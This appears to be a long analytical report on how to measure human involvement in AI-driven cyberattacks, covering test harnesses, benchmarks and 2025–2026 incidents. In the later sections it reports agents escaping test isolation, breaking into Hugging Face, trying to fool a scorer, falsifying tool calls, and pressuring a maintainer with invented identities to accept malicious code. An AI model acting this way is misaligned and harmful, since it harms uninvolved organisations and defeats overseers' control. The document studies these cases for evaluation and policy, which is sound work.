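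The strongest American measure of 2026 was also not based on an autonomy level. In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the reported trigger was the models' ability to find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The models did this on their own, but the skill, though alarming, covers only one phase of an operation.

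### What had been reported by February 2026

AISI tests what models can do on purpose-built networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also covers how attackers have used models. More than 100 experts guided the report, including some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, but it doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

The report distinguishes AI tools that assist a cyber operation from attacks that are "fully autonomous" and "end-to-end". It found growing evidence that such tools are being used, including by state-associated groups. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* quotes the report's finding that fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks "have not been reported". Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the GTG-1002 espionage campaign relied on people to check the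 AI's work, because the AI exaggerated its findings and invented some of them.

TechInformed's headline goes further than the sentence it quotes, because "can't" describes ability, while "have not been reported" describes only public evidence, and attackers seldom publish their methods. Bengio and colleagues had separate evidence about ability from the irrelevant commands, lost records and unrecovered errors described earlier. They saw the unrecovered errors as part of a wider weakness, in which leading systems solved expert-level problems but had trouble recovering from basic mistakes in long pieces of work. In programming, agents could by then reliably complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour.

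The evidence about ability went out of date first. Two months after the report, Mythos Preview completed an attack that would take a person 20 hours. By December, the Astra models were working on Zero Energy for most of a day or longer and repairing their own tools. The list of mistakes no longer describes the best models, though weaker and cheaper ones may still make them.

The February finding about real attacks became doubtful in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of a company that had nothing to do with the test. The target was real and nobody was guiding the models. Someone could still defend the February wording by arguing that an "attack" needs an attacker who intends it, and that OpenAI intended only a test. But Woodward and Rogoyski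 reject the idea that the models went rogue, because the models had instructions to find complex paths through a computer system and no reliable boundary to contain them. On that view, people supplied the goal, if carelessly, and the models did the rest, which makes the incident look more like an end-to-end attack.

The distinction has limited value for victims. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers with less expertise were already using AI to find flaws and write exploits.

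### The NCSC's forecasts

In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK agency responsible for cyber defence, assessed how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. Data Centre & Network News' *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027* reported its general message that AI would make attacks more frequent, more effective and harder to detect. But the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay in the loop.

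For most of the following year this looked safe. At the end of March 2026, the NCSC reported that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the whole attack. The NCSC added that the models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete attacks the following month.

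The part of the prediction about skilled people was wrong about what AI could do even before its date arrived, because nobody guided the Astra models through Zero Energy. It has been more accurate about what criminals and hostile states would do. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* describes the NCSC's account of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers connected agent software written for security testing to cheap open models, or to other models through illegally resold access, and let it search for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet. Some attempts caused breaches or outages. None of the flaws was new, but the attempts were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before.

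Such attacks may involve very little human work, but whether they contradict the forecast depends almost entirely on what "advanced" means. If an agent breaks into a thousand neglected servers through well-known flaws, the attack is fully automated but not advanced. Google DeepMind's old autonomy level covered this case.

The NCSC was similarly careful in its statements after Zero Energy. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, depending on how well the companies protect themselves. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The models got past automated protection in Zero Energy, but no person was monitoring for attacks, so the belief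 that AI attacks are easy to detect remains largely untested for the most capable models. The agency now advises companies to regard any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The NCSC's newer forecast will be harder to check than its 2025 one, which specified a degree of automation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports a warning from November 2026 that financially motivated hackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. That could mean a program that an AI helped write and a criminal launched by hand, or an agent that planned and ran the whole attack.

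Press reports on the attacks of late 2026 also use labels that don't specify what the AI did. The Jakarta Post calls a recent attack on a UK government department "AI-assisted", while Engadget calls what appears to be the same attack, on the Department for Work and Pensions, "AI-powered".

### The EU's definition of cyber offence

Companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, so its wording carries legal weight. The code names cyber offence as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. It describes the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, and mentions two ways a model could do this: making it much easier for people to become attackers, or making their operations much more damaging. It gives automated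 discovery of flaws as an example of how this might happen.

The code's definition is worded mostly in terms of uplift and damage, like Google DeepMind's current level. It treats automation as one means among several, so a model could pose the full risk even if a person approved every step. The definition also covers a model that attacks by itself, but doesn't grade it separately. Each company defines its own risk tiers under the code, which requires them to be measurable. OpenAI's response to that requirement includes Tiers 2 and 3, which refer to "hardened" targets without defining the term.

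## Measuring human involvement in tests

Suppose two teams test the same agent on copies of the freight company's network, and each reports that the agent reached the customer records in eight runs out of ten. The first team entered the goal and left. The second gave the agent a written plan and told it what to try next whenever it got stuck. Only the first team's result is evidence that the agent can work unassisted, but a reader can't tell the two results apart unless the teams describe what they did.

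People can contribute to a test in at least eight ways.

| Human work | In the freight test | What published results usually state |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Someone picks a network that is known to have a way in | The target, though seldom as a form of help |
| Writing the harness | Programmers decide what the agent remembers and when it must stop | The harness's name, sometimes its code |
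| Supplying tools | The agent receives ready-made programs for scanning and attacking | A list of the tools |
| Splitting the task | An expert divides the job into ordered steps | The steps, if the study compares plans |
| Giving hints | Someone mentions the login page | The hints, if the study varies them |
| Rescuing a stuck run | The tester suggests another machine | Sometimes the number of rescues, under rules that differ between studies |
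| Choosing among attempts | The team runs the agent ten times and reports the best run | The number of attempts, often far from the headline score |
| Checking the result | Someone confirms that the agent took the right file | The method, less often the effort |

The last column is a rough generalisation, and careful studies state more. A success rate by itself discloses none of the eight.

People on the defending side can also help an agent. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran agents against a real university network of about 8,000 machines. A researcher watched every run and could stop it, but no one advised the agents on the hacking. However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, which removed an obstacle that a real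 intruder would face.

How much a human contribution matters depends partly on how often someone has to repeat it. An attacker can use one harness against a thousand companies, so writing it adds very little work per attack, while each rescue takes an expert's time. A government worried about the number of attacks should therefore care more about rescues than about the harness. Someone who wants to know whether the model can plan an attack by itself should care about both.

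### A plan written by an expert

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, had language models attempt the same two attacks on a simulated company network and varied how much of the planning people did. The agent began with access to one machine and had to reach a protected file on another.

- In expert-defined mode, a person wrote the steps in order, with a check for each one.
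- In self-scaffolded mode, the agent divided the goal into steps and wrote its own checks.
- In fully autonomous mode, the agent received only the goal and had to survey the network before it could plan.

The table gives the number of steps completed in the easier attack.

| Model | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
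| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | No result |

Three models completed the expert's whole plan, but none completed every step of a plan it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the expert's nine steps in 17 minutes, while its fully autonomous run took 199 minutes and used nearly ten times as many tokens.

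The fractions are hard to compare because each agent chose its own number of steps. Opus 4.5 failed to obtain an administrator's credentials, one of its twenty steps, but achieved the goal by reaching the file another way. Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of its steps in fully autonomous mode without reaching the file. It would get credit for most of an intrusion if graded by steps, but would fail if graded only on the goal.

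Mamun and colleagues also report the best of several runs for each model and mode, so the results are upper limits. Another copy of the same model judged whether each step had succeeded. The researchers checked every verdict by hand for the runs with an expert's plan, but they describe no such check for the other two modes.

On the harder attack, no model completed more than six of the expert's ten steps. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better in every mode. The experiment is still useful for grading because nobody helped during a run in any of the three modes, so all three would get the same level on a scale based on live involvement, such as that of Feng and colleagues. OpenAI's condition that a model receive "only a high level desired goal" would exclude the runs with an expert's plan, including the only ones in which a model completed every step.

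The plan's contribution is less clear. Mamun and colleagues think that the agents often struggled mainly with carrying out the steps and recognising whether they had worked, rather than with forming a plan. If so, the expert's checks may have helped as much as the order of the steps.

### A set of actions designed by people

People can also write the actions that an agent chooses from. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that gives the model five broad tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, looking for information and taking data. The model decides which task to do next and where. Ordinary programs written by the researchers then carry it out using a library of known attacks. Two further services record what the agent has found and work out possible routes through the network.

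The team tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. It succeeded on 37 with Claude Sonnet 4. The same model succeeded on three when it had to write its own commands, using instructions that a security expert had helped prepare.

To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Singer and colleagues removed or replaced them on smaller sets of networks:

- Without the five broad tasks, the harness failed on all ten networks with all ten models tested, although the models could still choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions.
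- Without direct access to the two services, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten.
- When Claude Sonnet 3.5 carried out all five tasks as well as planning them, it failed on all three networks tested. It succeeded on all three when it took over only the movement between machines and the researchers' programs did the rest.

The choice of model mattered much less. Each of the ten models, including small and cheap ones, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks.

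Nobody intervened during Incalmo's runs, but the model did only part of the work, and the experiments suggest that it could not have done the rest. It would be fair to say that Incalmo can attack a company network autonomously with Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner, but not that the model can do so by itself. Readers would also need to know the test conditions: the networks had no defenders and only known flaws, and a network counted as a success if Incalmo obtained one important machine or file in any of five attempts. By stricter measures, Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and it obtained everything of value on nine networks.

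Mamun and colleagues object that a layer like Incalmo's hides the errors that models make when they have to issue commands themselves. This is a good objection to using Incalmo to measure a model, but it matters less for assessing the threat, because the code is public and attackers can use the layer too.

The layer seems to limit where the tool works. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, Incalmo with GPT-5 stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing. They attribute this to Incalmo's rigid structure. Their own harness, ARTEMIS, scored 53.2 with GPT-5 on a scale that rewards difficult and serious findings. With the same model, OpenAI's general coding harness scored 38.6 and CyAgent, a simpler hacking harness, scored 19.4.

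On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent harnesses scored almost the same with GPT-5 (48.6% and 45.9%). ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of long work, and a single puzzle needs little of either. A test on short puzzles can therefore fail to show the large difference a harness would make in a whole operation.

### Hints and rescues

A one-sentence hint can supply the hardest part of the work. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws when it received their descriptions and 7% when it didn't. The agent had no live help in either case. A report that gave only the 87% figure would have been accurate about the agent's independence but would have left out that someone else had already found the flaws.

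Two older benchmarks let a tester see where an agent stopped. Cybench divides its puzzles into smaller tasks, and AutoPenBench divides its 33 penetration-testing tasks into milestones. This is more informative than a pass or fail result but, like AISI's count of steps, it doesn't show what help the agent would have needed to continue.

Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that human testers had found but it had missed. Each flaw had five hints, ranging from a detailed description to just the name of the machine, and ARTEMIS had one attempt of up to two hours with each hint. According to the table of results, it found the flaw in 7 of 12 attempts with the three most detailed hints and in 1 of 8 with the two least detailed. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS could exploit the flaws but had trouble recognising what to look for.

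That is probably right, although single attempts are a weak basis for ranking the hints. ARTEMIS found one flaw with a weak hint after missing it with the strongest. The paper's text and table also conflict on which hints worked for that flaw.

Human interventions during a run are harder to standardise because testers have to decide what to count. *APT-Agent* (2026) compared a new autonomous tool with two others, including a version of PentestGPT that relies on a human operator. It counted a PentestGPT run as a failure if it needed more than three human interventions. APT-Agent succeeded in 84% of its runs and PentestGPT in 19%. The limit of three makes the comparison fairer to the autonomous tools, but the 19% therefore doesn't measure what a person and PentestGPT can achieve together. The figure might have been much higher with a limit of ten.

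Comparing an assisted tool with its autonomous successor doesn't isolate the effect of human involvement if the model has changed too. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested the older PentestGPT with Kimi K2.5 and the newer autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8. The paper warns that differences between the two versions show a change in capability but not its cause, so removing the operator might have helped, hurt or made no difference.

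Human involvement can lower a score. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) examined a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. Participants could use an assistant that ran on Claude models, and the researchers also gave the puzzles to autonomous agents running on the same models. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points after about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

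The comparison favours the agents somewhat. Each had up to three attempts at every puzzle, the second-place agent was the best of twelve combinations of harness and model, and most of the human participants were undergraduates. Still, the chat logs support Tang and colleagues' explanation that people often held the model back by making vague requests and leaving out context. Participants with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 62% for experienced users.

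The logs also contain some of the best evidence on nominal approval. Participants typically ran a suggested command and sent back its output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The puzzles' author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these users were mainly passing text between the AI and the computer. On a scale of human roles, they were operators because they typed everything themselves, but the AI made most of the decisions.

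### What one repair can do to a score

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent completes each with a probability of 0.98, and a failure at one step has no effect on the others. The agent completes the whole attack without help only if every step succeeds:

0.98³² ≈ 0.52

Now suppose a person may repair one failed step. The attack then also succeeds when exactly one step fails. Any of the 32 steps could be the one, so the extra probability is:

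32 × 0.02 × 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.34

The total is about 0.87, and a second permitted repair would raise it to about 0.97. Suppose a grader awards the level for unassisted operation to agents that succeed in at least 80% of runs. This agent falls well short without repairs, but it would appear to qualify if the test report counted repaired runs as successes and didn't mention the repairs.

The person does not need to be an expert for this to happen. If they only say "try that again", and the second try has the same 98% chance of success, the agent succeeds in about 86% of runs. A harness could send that message automatically, and the same success rate would then count as unassisted. When failures are random, the number of interventions is a poor measure of how much human skill the agent needs.

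Choosing among attempts has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 81% chance in sixteen, the number that OpenAI allowed GPT-5.3-Codex for each scenario on its cyber range. These higher figures have little relevance for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

Real attacks break the assumption of independence in several ways, and the value of a repair changes with each.

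Steps differ in difficulty. Suppose 31 of the steps always succeed and the remaining one has a 52% chance of success. The unassisted score is again 52%, but one expert repair now raises it to 100%. In the experiments by Mamun and colleagues, failures clustered at a few points, especially where the agent had to obtain credentials and take on another user's identity.

Repeated attempts can also all fail for the same reason. In its fully autonomous run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried and failed 15 times to obtain one set of credentials, using about 260,000 tokens. Telling it to try again would not have helped, but giving it the password would have solved the problem at once.

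One failure can also cause others. Some of the agents carried on as though they had credentials they had failed to obtain, so their later steps failed as well. If a person repairs only the last of these steps, the original mistake remains. Singer and colleagues likewise found that a badly executed attack on one machine kept the agent from discovering anything beyond it.

The arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every step as necessary. An agent may find a different route, as Opus 4.5 did when it reached the file without the administrator's credentials.

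Evaluators shouldn't calculate the success rate of a whole operation from the scores for its parts. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports that at most 31% of complete runs succeeded on the PentestEval benchmark, even where agents scored well on the separate stages. Multiplying the stages' success rates could produce such a drop on its own, so the figure doesn't prove that failures in one stage cause failures in later ones. But it is a good reason to test the whole operation, both with and without human help.

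### Reading the code without running the agent

A grader can identify some of the human contribution by reading the harness, as Cihon and colleagues did with their ten AutoGen applications. They checked how often each agent was set to consult a person, whether it could run arbitrary code, whether it worked inside an isolated container, and how many rounds of conversation it could have with other agents. Seven of the ten applications never consulted a person, which earned the highest score, and eight allowed arbitrary code.

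The method finds help that success rates don't show. Someone reading Incalmo's code would find the five tasks, the library of attacks and the route-finding service without having to attack a network. They would also find an expert's plan if the developers had stored one in the harness.

A setting may not mean what its name suggests. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult a person can continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without consulting anyone. A grader who checks only whether a human is in the loop could easily overestimate that person's control.

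The code also can't show what happened in a particular test, such as whether the tester suggested another machine, the team left out nine failed runs, or IT staff let a suspicious action through. Cihon and colleagues excluded how specific the agent's goals are and what happens when it fails, because these depend on the model or on how people use the application. Both matter when assigning an autonomy level in hacking.

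Code inspection and test runs therefore work best together, because the code shows what people prepared before the agent started and complete logs show what they did afterward.

### What a test report has to state

A reader needs at least the following before assigning a level:

- **The system:** the version of the model, the harness and its tools, and any plan, attack library or expert instructions inside it.
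- **The starting point:** who chose the target, whether it was known to have a way in, and what access and information the agent had.
- **The interventions:** what counted as one, how many there were, what each person contributed, and whether the score includes those runs.
- **The attempts:** how many there were, how each one ended, how much time and money each could use, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
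- **The result:** what counted as success, and who or what checked it.
- **The other side:** which defences were running, and whether anyone was watching, responding or letting the agent through.

A usable report on the freight job could be short. It might state that the agent started outside the network with only the goal, in a harness that contained no plan, and made ten attempts of up to twelve hours each while nobody was defending the network. The agent reached the customer records five times without help and four times after one message from the tester. Two of those messages told it to try again, and two told it which machine held the records. It failed once. A grader could use this to assign one level for unassisted work and another for supervised work. A reader who doesn't count "try again" as help could raise the number of unassisted successes from five to seven.

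## Grading real intrusions

Attackers don't publish records of their operations, so analysts of a real intrusion have to work out afterwards which steps the AI carried out and which people did. A victim has traces on its own network, and an AI developer has records of how customers used its model, but neither can see what the attackers did elsewhere.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding tool, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

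Human operators chose the targets and entered them into a harness they had built around Claude. The harness divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, and tracked progress so that work could resume after a break. Claude surveyed the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote and ran attacks, tried stolen credentials on other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

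People had to approve each major escalation: the move from reconnaissance to active attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, access to especially sensitive systems, and the final choice of what to take and keep. They also chose the target, which makes five kinds of human decision. Accounts of the campaign often mention four to six decision points, but Anthropic's full report gives no such count, and one kind of decision could come up several times in the same intrusion.

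People also had to check Claude's findings because some were exaggerated or invented, such as credentials that didn't work and public information presented as a critical discovery. According to Anthropic, the need for this careful checking remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Different grades for the same campaign

The scales described earlier would grade this campaign quite differently.

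| Scale | Grade for GTG-1002 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mayoral-Vilches's table of tasks (0 to 5) | Level 3, "semi-automated" | The AI planned, scanned and exploited, but had no repairs to make |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles (1 to 5) | Level 4, approver | People signed off the consequential steps |
| Shahriar and colleagues' survey (0 to 3) | Level 2 | The AI needed approval at critical points |
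| Ee and colleagues' definition of a HACCA | Not met | People directed the campaign |

Journalists and lawyers described the campaign in their own words. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) called it a large-scale attack "without major human intervention", and Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) said that autonomous AI agents had primarily orchestrated it. Both descriptions are defensible if they refer to the volume of work. But when a human decides which government agency to steal from and which of its files to keep, that is surely a major intervention, even if it takes ten minutes.

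Anthropic describes the AI as having a minimal role when the campaign began, working nearly autonomously during reconnaissance, and writing up the results fully autonomously. Quoting only one of these descriptions could make the whole campaign seem either closely supervised or almost entirely independent.

Anthropic's later analysis also makes the data-theft phase harder to grade. In an example from the 2025 report, Claude downloaded a database's contents by itself, and people then approved what to exfiltrate. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that people directed the final extraction to the attackers' machine. The two accounts may describe different intrusions or different stages of the same one. A grader who relied only on the 2025 report would probably grade the AI as more autonomous in this phase.

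### What the 80–90% counts

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the "tactical" work independently. It bases the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't publish the underlying count, so outsiders can't check the figure or repeat the calculation for another intrusion.

Anthropic also changes units within the report, describing the AI's 80–90% as a share of tactical work and the humans' 10–20% as a share of "total effort". If choosing targets and authorising escalation are strategic decisions, they don't count as tactical work, so people could have made twice as many of them without lowering the AI's share.

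Later accounts dropped the qualification. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a law firm's summary, says Claude executed 80–90% "of the operation". Underhill puts the figure at up to 90% of "intrusion activity". Both phrases could easily include the human decisions that the original figure leaves out.

Measuring human involvement by time gives a different result. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. If the longer runs needed the longer reviews, people accounted for only about 3–5% of the combined time. The estimate of 10–20% must therefore include something besides these reviews or measure effort in some other way.

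Those short reviews are also hard to reconcile with the careful validation that Anthropic says Claude's errors required. Perhaps the attackers checked results at other times, or learned from later steps which credentials worked. The approvals might also have been a formality. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so it couldn't measure what people did with other tools. It also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and those teams' work may not be in the estimate.

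The campaign reached several operations per second, which Anthropic cites as proof that an autonomous model was at work. That speed does show that nobody typed every command, but an ordinary scanner can also send many requests per second. Claude also interpreted what it found and chose what to examine next, which is better evidence of autonomy. But the division of labour between Claude and the surrounding software is unclear, because Anthropic says in one passage that Claude broke attacks into tasks and in another that the software managed the phases.

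### Three shares of one intrusion

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI agent to break into the freight company, and investigators later obtain complete records from both sides. People took 5 of the 1,000 recorded actions and made 5 of the 12 major decisions. They spent 15 hours on an operation that would have taken them 100 hours without AI.

| What the investigators count | People's part | The AI's share |
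|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 5 of 1,000 | 99.5% |
| Major decisions | 5 of 12 | 58% |
| Human labour saved | 15 hours instead of 100 | 85% |

All three percentages are correct. A headline could call the attack "99.5% autonomous" or "58% autonomous" without misreporting a single number in the records.

The AI's share of actions is the easiest measure to calculate from a log and the easiest to inflate. If the agent had got stuck and repeated a useless check 9,000 times, people would have taken 5 of 10,000 actions instead of 5 of 1,000. The AI's share would have risen from 99.5% to 99.95%, so worse performance would have counted as greater autonomy.

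The share of decisions is closer to what most people mean by control, but investigators have to agree on which decisions were major. If one investigator considered three of the AI's seven decisions routine, the AI's share would fall to four of nine, or 44%. Decisions also differ in importance, and choosing the freight company as the victim may matter more than the other eleven decisions combined.

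The share of labour is the most useful measure for estimating how many attacks the group could carry out. It requires an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, which no log contains. It also depends on whether the 15 hours include building the harness. If the harness took another 60 hours and the group used it only once, the total would be 75 hours and the saving would fall to 25%. If the group used it against 30 companies, the number GTG-1002 targeted, it would add two hours per company and the saving would be 83%.

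A percentage without a unit can therefore mean almost anything between these figures. Even with a unit, it doesn't show whether the human part was essential. If the agent would have stopped without the group's five decisions, it couldn't have carried out the attack alone, even if it performed 99.5% of the actions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had no human operators comparable to GTG-1002's. It began during ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack a given program through a given flaw. OpenAI ran the test in environments it intended to isolate from the internet, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work switched off.

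Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their task in the intended way looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and then that they could reach the internet through it.

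METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work separately. About 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

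The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. They found login credentials that users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these and several software flaws to break into the company's live systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of the dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from one foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines.

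Agents also organised the work. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board, and METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents developed signals for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Many of these agents had a supervisor under Feng and colleagues' definition, in which a user can be another agent, but no person supervised the group as a whole.

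OpenAI's staff made decisions that affected the attack. On 27 June, before the attack began, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced the activity to the test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July they took the compromised software store offline, and testing resumed two days later with new restrictions. They didn't link the Hugging Face intrusion to their agents until 20 July, a week after it ended.

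None of these were human decision points in the attack, because the agents didn't wait for an answer. The staff could have shut the agents down, which makes them observers on Feng and colleagues' scale and puts the agents at Level 5. But the staff had a poor view of what the agents were doing, so grading them as "on the loop" would credit them with supervision they couldn't provide.

### The case for "fully autonomous"

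Hugging Face had to grade the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" that took tens of thousands of automated actions. As the victim, the company couldn't have ruled out that a person approved the main steps, as in GTG-1002. OpenAI's records later supported Hugging Face's description.

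The best-known label came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, called the incident "the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack". Its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gives the reason that "No human directed the attack." *Hugging Face security incident explained* (2026), from the security company Silverfort, applies a similar test and says that nobody was in the loop for the decisions that controlled the attack.

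These criteria clearly separate the two cases. GTG-1002 fails them because people approved its escalations, however little time that took. At Hugging Face, agents chose the victim, found the way in, divided the work and decided when to go further. METR's evidence for this includes about 1,300 transcripts, which contain the agents' reasoning. Its investigators estimate that the agents in these transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

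The evidence has gaps. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small tests. They saw no sign of a more ambitious cover-up but couldn't exclude one. These problems make the details less certain but give little reason to suspect a hidden human operator.

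### The case against the label

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* objects that people trained the models to find security weaknesses, gave them a hacking test and removed some safeguards. Like Mayoral-Vilches's argument about XBOW's designers, this objection would rule out full autonomy for any AI.

The point about safeguards is stronger. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with a released product's harness and instructions. So people's choices had a large effect on whether an attack would happen. But those choices don't explain how the agents carried out the attack, which is what an autonomy level is supposed to grade.

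It is also debatable whether the attack was end-to-end. OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. METR found that their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and that they never found a general way to do so in the period it investigated. Judged as a break-in, the operation was complete. Judged against the agents' own goal, it failed. (It was probably unnecessary too. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they held back because they feared a check on their methods that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on.)

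The agents also depended on OpenAI for computing power, though they found some resources elsewhere. Many of their runs ended around the start of 12 July, for reasons that METR couldn't establish, and by that morning every central coordinator it had identified was gone. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the attack had produced little of use. A HACCA, as Ee and colleagues define it, would have to obtain its own computers and keep itself running.

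"First" is the least certain part of the label. Axios was more cautious, calling the breach "one of the first documented cases" of an agent driving an attack. Surreal Strokes (2026), a blog, credits the security firm Sysdig with documenting an intrusion by an autonomous agent on 10 May, two months earlier. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but it shows how much a claim to be first depends on the definition. OpenAI claims only that this was the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation, which an earlier attack by a single agent wouldn't contradict.

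"Fully autonomous" fairly describes the attack if it means that no person directed or approved it, but is too strong if it means that the agents could have launched and sustained it without an organisation behind them. The methods need not be new under either meaning. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy, rather than its methods, as new.

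### Attacks that AISI hadn't asked for

Two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, AISI discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

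In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says the attempts nearly succeeded in several cases.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
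|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do this. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, so one run could influence later ones. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

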